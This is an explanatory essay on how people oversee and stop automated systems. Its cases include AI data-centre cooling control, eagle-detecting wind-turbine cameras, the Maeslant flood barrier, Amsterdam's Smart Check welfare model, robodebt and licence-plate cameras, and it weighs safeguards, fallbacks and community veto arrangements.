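| What the software does | Sets chillers, pumps and fans | Stops single turbines | Closes and opens the gates |
| If the software is off | Older control rules take over | Turbines keep turning | A team has to work the gates |
| If it does too little | Servers overheat | Eagles die | Homes flood |
| If it does too much | The plant wastes electricity | Other power stations make up the lost power | Ships wait, and river water collects behind the gates |

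### From advice to control in Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out by hand, which they found too laborious. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which controls the equipment directly. Because its changes go ahead unless something or someone blocks them, other safeguards have to replace the operator's check.

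Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the one that would use the least energy within its safety limits. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, two of which apply before any equipment responds. First, the system discards actions in which it has low confidence. Second, the cloud software checks the chosen action against limits that the operators have set, and the building's control system checks it against its own limits. The local check can catch a fault in the cloud software, but not a mistake that appears in both sets of limits.

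While the system runs, the cloud and the plant stay in constant communication, and a monitor checks for broken limits. The other four safeguards deal with ending AI control. If the AI breaks a limit, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state. The switch is gradual to avoid jolting the equipment. The conventional control rules are ready to take over, and operators can leave AI control at any time. Their commands take priority over the AI's.

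This caution gives up some energy savings. Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and planned to widen the range later. Efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later. Gamble and Gao do not say how much more a wider range would have saved. Google had reported a reduction of up to 40 per cent in 2016, but that figure is a maximum and the 30 per cent is an average, so the difference between them does not measure the savings lost to caution. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be of little use for predicting what another operator would save.

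### Trials in ordinary buildings

DeepMind and Google later tested a similar controller with Trane, a company that provides building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports three-month trials at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days. On the AI's days, the cooling used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

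The controller averaged the predictions of ten neural networks and, to account for uncertainty, added a margin equal to the spread among them. Suppose the cooling water must stay below 45 degrees Fahrenheit. If the networks predict 44.5 degrees on average with a spread of 0.3, the total is 44.8 and the action remains available. If the spread is 0.8, the total is 45.3 and the controller discards the action.

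The conventional controller ran the plant by default. The AI could take over only after an operator flipped a switch, and control returned to the conventional controller automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The AI's developers and Trane could also each switch the AI off, after which Trane had to switch it back on by hand.

The limits were hard to write. The building managers could recognise when something was wrong, but nobody had ever asked them to list every rule in advance. The final list had 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the results of those actions. Some contradicted each other and left the AI with nothing it was allowed to do. Others forbade settings that the conventional controller used routinely. That controller also broke the limits on results about as often as the AI did, so handing control back to it made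 the plant more familiar to its operators but not clearly safer.

Ordinary maintenance can also disrupt a learned controller. A sensor inside a chiller once read two degrees higher than the main sensor in the supply pipe. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 degrees, which produced water at the permitted 45. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor overnight, the same setting would have produced water at 47 degrees, and the AI's developers might have learned of the repair only when the water became too warm.

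Luo and colleagues trained the AI mainly on data from periods when it was in control, because the conventional controller varied its settings too little to produce informative data. Regular takeovers on the hottest afternoons would therefore leave a gap in the AI's data, as the caretaker's overrides did in the office scheduler's log.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment. Newer trials have run in working data centres. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues controlled the fans and water valves in a large commercial data centre for 2,000 hours, saving 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling energy without breaking any safety limit. That is encouraging, but the trial covered less than three months of operation. By a common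 statistical rule of thumb, 2,000 hours without a failure is still compatible with a true rate of about 13 failures a year.

The data centre operator Equinix uses AI to adjust temperature and humidity at several sites. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) reports a saving of 900 megawatt-hours a year at one site in Frankfurt. A software gateway blocks any setting outside the safe range and reports the rejection to the model, which learns not to propose similar settings.

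Benitez, who works for Equinix, also says that "dashboards are dead" because staff have no time to look at them. He presents this as an argument for automation, but it weakens the case for relying on an operator to exit automated control. The gateway then has to catch nearly every problem, though it can detect only those its limits describe.

Needless stops do little harm here. At Frankfurt, a day without the AI would waste about 2.5 megawatt-hours, so an operator who even slightly suspects a problem should switch it off. A more likely mistake is forgetting to switch it back on, which would waste the full 900 megawatt-hours over a year.

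### Cameras that stop turbines for eagles

At some wind farms, an AI system stops the turbines. Duke Energy's Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming has 110 turbines in an area where golden eagles are common. From 2014, human observers there ordered turbines stopped when eagles came near. A camera system called IdentiFlight replaced the observers in 2018 and 2019.

*Eagles enter rotor-swept zones of wind turbines at rates that vary* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system that stops wind turbines when eagles come near. Fixed cameras detect moving objects, and a movable camera estimates their distance and photographs them ten times a second. If software classifies an object as an eagle with at least 90 per cent confidence, and the bird is within 150 metres of a turbine, the system sends that turbine a stop command. Between 150 and 350 metres, it sends the command only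 if the bird's path would take it into the area swept by the blades within a set number of seconds.

When the AI controlling a cooling plant fails, the plant goes back to its old controller, but when a camera that watches for eagles fails, the wind turbine keeps turning as if there were no eagles. A fail-safe design would stop the turbines a camera covers whenever its signal disappeared, or at least send an observer.

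McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2021), in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, compared Top of the World with a wind farm 15 kilometres away without automated curtailment. After the cameras were installed, eagle deaths fell by 63 per cent at Top of the World and rose by 113 per cent at the other site. The researchers concluded that the cameras had reduced deaths by 82 per cent relative to the neighbouring site (uncertainty range 75 to 89 per cent).

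The statisticians Huso and Dalthorp (2023) disputed this in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*. They objected that the study compared four years before the cameras with only one year after, at a single site, and ignored year-to-year variation in deaths. They also questioned the assumption that, without the cameras, deaths at Top of the World would have risen in step with those at its neighbour, and asked why the analysis left out 7 of 42 reported deaths. Their corrected estimate was a 50 per cent reduction, with a range from an 89 per cent reduction to a 159 per cent increase.

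In their reply, McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2023) explained that the seven eagles had lain outside the search areas or that people had found them by chance, so they did not meet the study's criteria. They complained that the reanalysis ignored the neighbouring site and said that including it restored support for the cameras. They also pointed to their own updated analysis, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (2022). It left out the period when workers were still installing the cameras and compared only turbines of the same model, 66 at each site. Searchers had found these dead eagles:

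| | Before the cameras (4 years) | After (about 16 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the World | 18 | 2 |
| Neighbouring wind farm | 7 | 4 |

The count at Top of the World fell from 18 eagles to 2, or 11 per cent of its earlier level, while the neighbour's fell from 7 to 4, or 57 per cent. Dividing the first percentage by the second cancels out the different lengths of the two periods and gives 19 per cent, a reduction of 81 per cent. If searchers had found one more eagle at Top of the World and one fewer at its neighbour in the later period, the reduction would have been only 61 per cent.

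The full analysis, which also allows for carcasses that searchers missed, gives 85 per cent with a range from 12 to 100. The researchers concede there that their original range was too narrow, so Huso and Dalthorp were right about the uncertainty. The cameras probably save eagles, but nobody yet knows how many, and both sides want data from more sites and years.

The comparison was also a harder test for the cameras than it looks, because observers had been ordering stops at Top of the World since 2014, and the cameras apparently had to outperform them. Human observers at 13 wind farms in southern Spain halved griffon vulture deaths, so they are a worthwhile but expensive fallback.

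### Eagles, electricity and who sets the threshold

The cameras stop turbines for many birds that would not have been harmed. Of 10,222 eagle flights that passed within 150 metres of a turbine, only 29.5 per cent entered the area swept by the blades. The system also often mistakes other large birds for eagles. Each of these stops reduces the electricity generated, but none of the studies measured by how much.

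An invented example shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose a wind farm makes 20,000 stops a year, each losing 0.1 megawatt-hours of electricity, and five fewer eagles die. The farm loses 2,000 megawatt-hours, or 400 per eagle saved. At $40 per megawatt-hour, that is $16,000 per eagle, before counting the cameras. BirdGuides' *Smart cameras that pause wind turbines reduce eagle deaths* puts the cameras at £110,000 to install and about £6,000 a year to maintain. If they save half as many eagles as their supporters think, the cost per eagle doubles. If a gas power station replaces the lost electricity, it emits roughly 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which harms people and animals far from Wyoming.

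Setting a separate threshold for each turbine could reduce both kinds of harm. The chance that an approaching eagle would enter the blades' path ranged from 19 per cent at the safest turbine to 45 per cent at the most dangerous, yet the system applied the same rule to all of them. It could let eagles come closer to the safer turbines before stopping them, and stop the more dangerous ones earlier.

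Managers have no time to review a stop when an eagle is ten seconds from the blades, so people overrule this system mainly by changing its settings. In August 2018, the wind farm let eagles come closer before a stop, reducing the inner distance from 200 to 150 metres and the warning time from 30 seconds to 10. A year later, it raised the warning time to 15 seconds. Managers can set these values according to the risk they are willing to accept, but that risk falls on the eagles, and the managers also sell the electricity. A fairer arrangement would let anyone on site order an extra stop but require a wildlife authority to approve looser settings.

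Huso and Dalthorp note that energy companies may face prosecution when protected species die, which gives the eagles some indirect protection, but other birds have less. When the software mistakes a hawk for an eagle and triggers a stop, engineers count the stop as an error, although it may have saved the hawk.

### A flood barrier that closes itself

The Maeslant Barrier stands in the canal that connects the port of Rotterdam and the rivers Rhine and Maas to the North Sea. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, the barrier closes automatically when forecasts put the water more than 3 metres above the national reference level near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. A team monitors the process and can intervene by hand. The decision software, BOS, follows programmed rules rather than learning. According to *Software Engineering with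 Formal Methods* (2008), BOS also decides when to reopen the gates, since it has to protect the city without needlessly blocking ships.

The Dutch government chose automation because it distrusted manual control. CGI, the company that built BOS, says that people fail once in every 1,000 decisions and that the ministry therefore considered a computer safer. A single figure is too simple, because people's error rates vary enormously with the task, as the pilots who land from unstable approaches show. Deciding whether to close off a major port in a storm is not routine. But the ministry may still be right that a computer is safer, because the team rarely gets to practise on a real flood.

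The team's power to intervene can also make the barrier less reliable. Suppose BOS makes a wrong decision in one storm out of 1,000, and the team corrects 90 per cent of those. By the rule for useful overrides, the team helps only if it wrongly interferes with fewer than about one in 1,100 correct decisions. If it interfered wrongly once in 500 storms, the barrier would fail about twice as often as it would with the computer alone.

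Closing the gates too late or too early can cause flooding. If the team closes them too late, the sea reaches the low-lying land behind the barrier (described in Sewberath-Misser, 2022). If it closes them too early, river water builds up behind them. For example, if the rivers brought 2,000 cubic metres of water a second into an area of 100 square kilometres, the water there would rise by about 7 centimetres an hour, so closing three hours too soon would add about 22 centimetres. This puts upstream towns at risk, and the closure delays ships on both sides of the barrier. Someone who takes over from BOS therefore needs forecasts for the river as well as the sea, and has to plan the reopening before closing the gates.

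Tools that only advise are much easier to overrule. Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues, in *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model*, studied forecasts that help managers decide when to maintain a barrier. These forecasts don't move the gates, and a manager who distrusts one can postpone the work. But the effect of a forecast depends on what it controls. Deltares (2018), a Dutch research institute, describes models that predict high water to inform the decision whether to close a barrier. A person making that decision can compare the forecast with what she sees, but if the forecast feeds BOS, an error can move the gates unless the team notices it in time.

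### Harm that comes after the chance to stop

An operator can respond to an overheated server within minutes, but an eagle's death may go unnoticed for weeks. Searchers at Top of the World checked the ground every 30 days, so managers might have changed the settings by the time a carcass was found.

Eagle deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether looser settings are causing more of them. Suppose 1.5 eagles die in an average year, close to the updated estimate for Top of the World with its cameras. At least three will die by chance in about one year in five. If looser settings doubled the average to three, fewer than three would still die in about 42 per cent of years. A manager who waits for clear proof of harm could wait for years. It makes more sense to try looser settings on a few turbines for a limited time, and to return to the stricter ones unless the evidence supports the change.

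People at a site may notice problems that the formal evidence leaves out. The researchers had good reason to exclude eagles found by chance, because such finds depend on who happens to walk past. That reason doesn't apply to the wind farm's manager, who should check a turbine's camera if three dead birds are found beneath it, even by chance.

Cooling can cause slow harm too. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, which may come from a river or aquifer that other people use. Google says that it balances energy use against water use and that its projects replenished about 7.7 billion gallons of water in 2025. Replenishment helps a dry well only if the water returns to the source that feeds it. The controller that Luo and colleagues tested looked 15 minutes ahead, and its reward included electricity use but not water use. A falling water table would not have triggered a return to the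 old controller, which might have used just as much water.

A seasonal limit on water use could prevent this, just as a daily spending limit catches many small orders. The operator would have to measure the water, publish the figures and let an outside body, such as the local water authority, tighten the limit. A farmer whose well is running dry could then complain to an office that can act, rather than to a control room where nobody can change the settings.

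## The say of communities over systems that decide about them

A farmer can see his well running dry. People who apply for welfare or drive past a police camera may not know that software is assessing them, and somebody else usually decides whether it keeps running. The argument for letting them halt it has three premises:

1. They bear the harm when the system is wrong.
2. They see its errors first.
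3. Officials have weak reasons to stop it.

If all three are true, the people with the most at stake and the best information have no control over the system.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is the strongest. If a system wrongly flags a welfare applicant, she may wait for money she needs for rent, hand over her bank statements and find an investigator at her door. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes a Danish benefit recipient who compared the fear of a fraud investigation to "sitting at the end of the gun". But when a system misses a case it should have flagged, other people bear some of the harm. Taxpayers lose money to fraud, and recipients who were overpaid by mistake may have to repay the money.

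People affected by a system can notice errors in their own cases but may not see that the errors form a pattern. An applicant knows at once that a letter has her income wrong, but not whether a thousand other people got letters with the same mistake. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on other people, who often didn't know the system existed. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard of it. People can find a pattern if they pool what they know. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change the care of 1,200 patients.

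Officials have more reason to shut down a system when outsiders are watching it. Oregon halted a four-year pilot of a child welfare tool two weeks after a critical news story. Without such scrutiny, an agency may count only its own gains and losses. Suppose a fraud model saves a city $5,000 a week but costs wrongly flagged applicants $15,000 in late rent, lost working time and distress. Shutting it down would leave people better off overall, but a city that counts only its own savings would keep it running.

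The same arithmetic counts against giving applicants the final say. If a better model reduced their losses to $2,000, it would do more good than harm, but applicants who voted only in their own interest would still switch it off.

### Vetoes, capture and people who stay silent

A small board may not speak for everyone it represents. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and its recipients' council had up to 15 members, so eight members could have outvoted the rest. Communities also disagree. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 60 per cent of Indian respondents supported using facial recognition to identify protesters, who would presumably oppose it.

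An agency or an organised group can also capture a board by choosing its members or by turning up to every meeting. Drawing some members by lot, limiting their terms and publishing their votes would make capture harder. Members with little time or technical help might still depend on the agency's explanations.

People who lose out when a useful system stops often don't object, because they never learn what it would have done for them. If a fraud model spared 100 innocent applicants an investigation each year, none of them would know to defend it. A board should therefore have to consider an estimate of such losses before it votes on a shutdown.

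These objections are stronger against a permanent veto than a temporary one. If a board could suspend a system for 60 days, and the elected council then had to decide, eight people could delay a good system but not end it. The delay would still do some harm, and the board's power would be nearly useless if the council always sided with the agency.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), based on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, recounts its history. Caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of them. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and find more real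 errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic adds to the score. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. More than half of its training cases needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so the model was likely to overestimate how many applications needed investigation.

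Leaving out nationality did not make the model neutral, because other characteristics can vary with it. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

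Both groups had grounds to complain, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken, while non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were far more likely to be flagged. The figures imply that, in the investigators' judgement, about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications in the test data deserved investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. When groups differ in this way, closing the gap in one kind of error tends to widen the gap in another.

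The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. It reweighted the training cases according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality. That nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the third row grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct.

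### The recipients' council and the pilot

The city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, made up of benefit recipients and their advocates, in late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's personal data in this way. The council also objected to treating age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website. The developers removed variables such as year of birth but carried on.

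The city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Council member Elisabeth IJmker felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked. So neither the people affected nor their elected representatives had decided whether the pilot should go ahead.

In the pilot, in the spring and summer of 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others, the reverse of the bias in the first version. The journalists also found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at picking the right ones. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of flags but would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

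The city gives a different account on its website, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It gives no figures for the model's better performance. Lighthouse Reports, which worked from results the city supplied, notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot. If so, nobody could compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications, and the journalists' less favourable account has more evidence behind it.

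The city may be right about the bias, though. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, a difference of 22 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one test in nine. The project team wanted another twelve months to find out whether the city was right.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed on April 17, 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

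In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article from Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, Cursor, the researcher Hilde Weerts says it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination by algorithms completely, partly because people can only establish it after it has happened. Caseworkers could not guarantee that they would never discriminate either, so certainty is an impossible standard. Groot Wassink's decision to stop was reasonable even without proof of bias, because the model flagged too many people and, in a recent national scandal, the tax authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud.

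The Participation Council deserves only part of the credit for stopping the model. Its advice improved the model, but the city did not stop it until 20 months later, after the pilot had gone badly and an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had also called for it to end. A veto in March 2022 would have spared some people a needless investigation. But it would have come two months before the city first ran the model on recent applications, and the tests that followed showed that the caseworkers were biased too.

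In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A new advisory council followed a year later. Under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), the city executive appoints the council's six to twelve members and can dismiss them for serious reasons. Former members of the old council cannot join. The executive must consider advice that arrives on time, normally within six weeks, but does not have to follow it, so the recipients' representatives would still have no power to stop another Smart Check if the city proposed one.

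### Why agencies abandon their systems

Amsterdam stopped early by comparison. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated government systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand that agencies had cancelled or paused, or that lawmakers had banned. Thirty-one were in use, nine had reached a pilot or test, and three were in development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that apparently came before any use.

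Several reasons could apply to one system. The most common were:

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |

Officials therefore acted on doubts about effectiveness more than twice as often as on their own concerns about fairness or privacy. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) similarly found from incident reports and a survey of practitioners that organisations often abandon AI systems for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as cost, poor data or a lack of skilled staff. A residents' group that can show a system doesn't work may thus get further than one that shows only that it is unfair.

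These counts can't show that protest works, because Redden and colleagues looked only at systems that had ended. Protest preceded 26 of those endings, but it may also have failed against many systems that are still running. Johnson and colleagues included failures as well, and of their 40 systems, 24 (60 per cent) had been abandoned in at least one place and 16 were still in use. However, they chose well-documented cases, so 60 per cent is not the success rate of campaigns in general.

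Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice, usually after highly visible criticism. The court cases took far longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement.

Most owners who ended a system did not revisit its past decisions, and the harm it had done was rarely repaired. British exam boards were an exception when they replaced grades set by an algorithm with teachers' assessments. In Arkansas, three people whose care an algorithm had cut shared a $460,000 settlement, but hundreds of others in the same position got nothing.

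### Robodebt and the limits of individual appeal

Australia's robodebt scheme shows how long officials can ignore a correct warning. It ran from 2016 to 2019 and used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. A computer divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while receiving benefits.

Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. Her income averaged $500 a fortnight over the year, so she appeared to have hidden that amount in every fortnight of her claim. She then had to prove that she owed nothing, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had since closed.

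Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. From March 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in individual cases that an average alone did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and they did not bind the department in other cases, so the department could cancel one person's debt and still use averaging to demand money from others.

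The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling and days before the Federal Court declared a debt calculated that way unlawful. In May 2020 the government promised to repay A$721 million on 470,000 debts, and a royal commission later found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Robodebt supports all three premises of the argument for community power. Recipients bore the harm, many knew at once that the figures were wrong, and a government that expected large savings had little wish to look closely. But recipients had no way to turn many individual complaints into one decision about the scheme. If, for example, 50 successful appeals on the same ground had automatically suspended new demands, the government would have had to defend averaging years earlier.

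### Cameras that outlast a city's decision

A city that decides to stop using an AI system may not control the equipment. Police in many American cities use cameras that photograph passing cars, and software that reads the licence plates and stores the time and place in a searchable database. One large supplier, Flock Safety, generally owns the cameras and runs the database, so the city is more like a subscriber.

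In August 2025, an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had given federal border officers access to data from the state. Evanston, a city north of Chicago, switched off its 19 cameras and gave notice to end the contract. Flock took down 15 of the 18 fixed cameras, then put them back up in September without the city's permission. Evanston sent a cease-and-desist order and covered the cameras with plastic bags.

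Covering the lens with a bag was crude, but it was the only measure that did not depend on Flock's cooperation. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted in October 2025 to pause its cameras. The city ended the contract in December, after Flock had installed two more cameras without the city's knowledge. Mountain View, California, turned its cameras off in February 2026 after its police found that outside agencies had searched the data without permission.

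These cases show that ending a contract, disabling a camera, closing outside access and deleting stored records are separate acts. They involve one supplier and a handful of cities, so they don't show how often attempts to stop a system fail. A city should write all four acts into the contract, with a deadline for each and a penalty for every day's delay, and send someone to check that they were done. The city still can't recall records that another agency has already copied, and a driver who crosses the city line may pass an identical camera in the next town.

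Suppliers can also sell a rejected product elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues describe how PredPol, a predictive policing company, renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software. It still had contracts with dozens of cities, and another company later acquired some of its technology.

### Six ways to give people a say

The arrangements that cities could use differ in what they stop and how soon:

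| Arrangement | What it can stop | How fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval by the elected council | A system that has not started | Before any harm | Faults may appear only in use |
| Resident board with power to suspend | The whole running system, for a limited time | Days, if it can meet at short notice | May be captured, or speak for a few |
| Expiry date | The whole system, unless the council renews it | On a fixed date, perhaps years away | Renewal can become routine |
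| Individual appeal | One decision | Weeks to years | The system keeps running for everyone else |
| Right to trigger a review | Nothing, unless the law suspends the system meanwhile | Months | Needs enough people who know they are affected |
| Withdrawal of community data | Future use of that data | At once for new data, slowly for a trained model | People who need a benefit often can't refuse |

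Prior approval would have given Amsterdam's city council a vote before the pilot instead of a notice, but such a vote depends on what officials disclose. In its entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated nearly all groups more equally than caseworkers did and was better at choosing whom to investigate. The pilot did not support these claims, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes them and lists the model only as "out of use".

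An expiry date helps most against inertia, because officials have to persuade the council to keep the system instead of critics having to persuade officials to act. If officials fail or forget, the system ends. If a system expires every two years and a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, people wait a year on average for the next vote. That is too long for a fault that sends out thousands of false debt notices, so a city also needs a faster way to suspend the system. The agency should have to publish the system's error rates for each group and the number of successful appeals, so that renewal doesn't become a formality.

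Withdrawing data works better for groups than for individuals. A neighbourhood association with its own cameras can stop sharing footage with the police, but a welfare applicant who withholds her income records will probably lose her claim. Withdrawing records also doesn't undo a model's earlier training on them, which affects the model until its owner retrains or deletes it.

The strongest combination is probably council approval before launch, an expiry date, and a resident board that can briefly suspend the system and force a vote. The board should also receive individual appeals, because they show where errors cluster. No city in these studies has tested the whole combination. A small town may not find enough people to run it, but could share a board with its neighbours, which would also make sense when they all use the same supplier.

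### What takes over when the system stops

When Amsterdam ended Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own tests. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the stop "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The city reports that people rated the handling of their benefit applications 8.0 out of 10 in 2023, but that average can't show whether investigators wrongly visit one group more often than another.

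Stopping a system can still be right when the older practice is also unfair. A model applies the same mistake to every applicant, while caseworkers differ, and some can correct a wrong score from the original records, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did. But caseworkers can also treat identical applicants differently, and their reasoning is harder to inspect than a model's 15 listed characteristics. A fair comparison applies the same measures to both processes over the same months.

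Choosing people at random would treat groups alike, but most of the people investigated would not have committed fraud. If investigators picked 70 of every 1,000 applications at random and 3 per cent were fraudulent, they would catch about two frauds and investigate 68 other people. A much smaller random sample, say ten in 1,000, would be useful for measuring how many errors caseworkers miss in each group, which investigating only suspicious applications can't reveal.

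Agencies need a replacement ready before they stop using a system. According to Johnson and colleagues, who recommend budgeting for a fallback from the start, officials had to rush to train human assessors when courts ruled care algorithms unlawful. The replacement can do a different job. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply, and IJmker's colleagues on the city council would have liked to spend the money on staff who talk to recipients in person.
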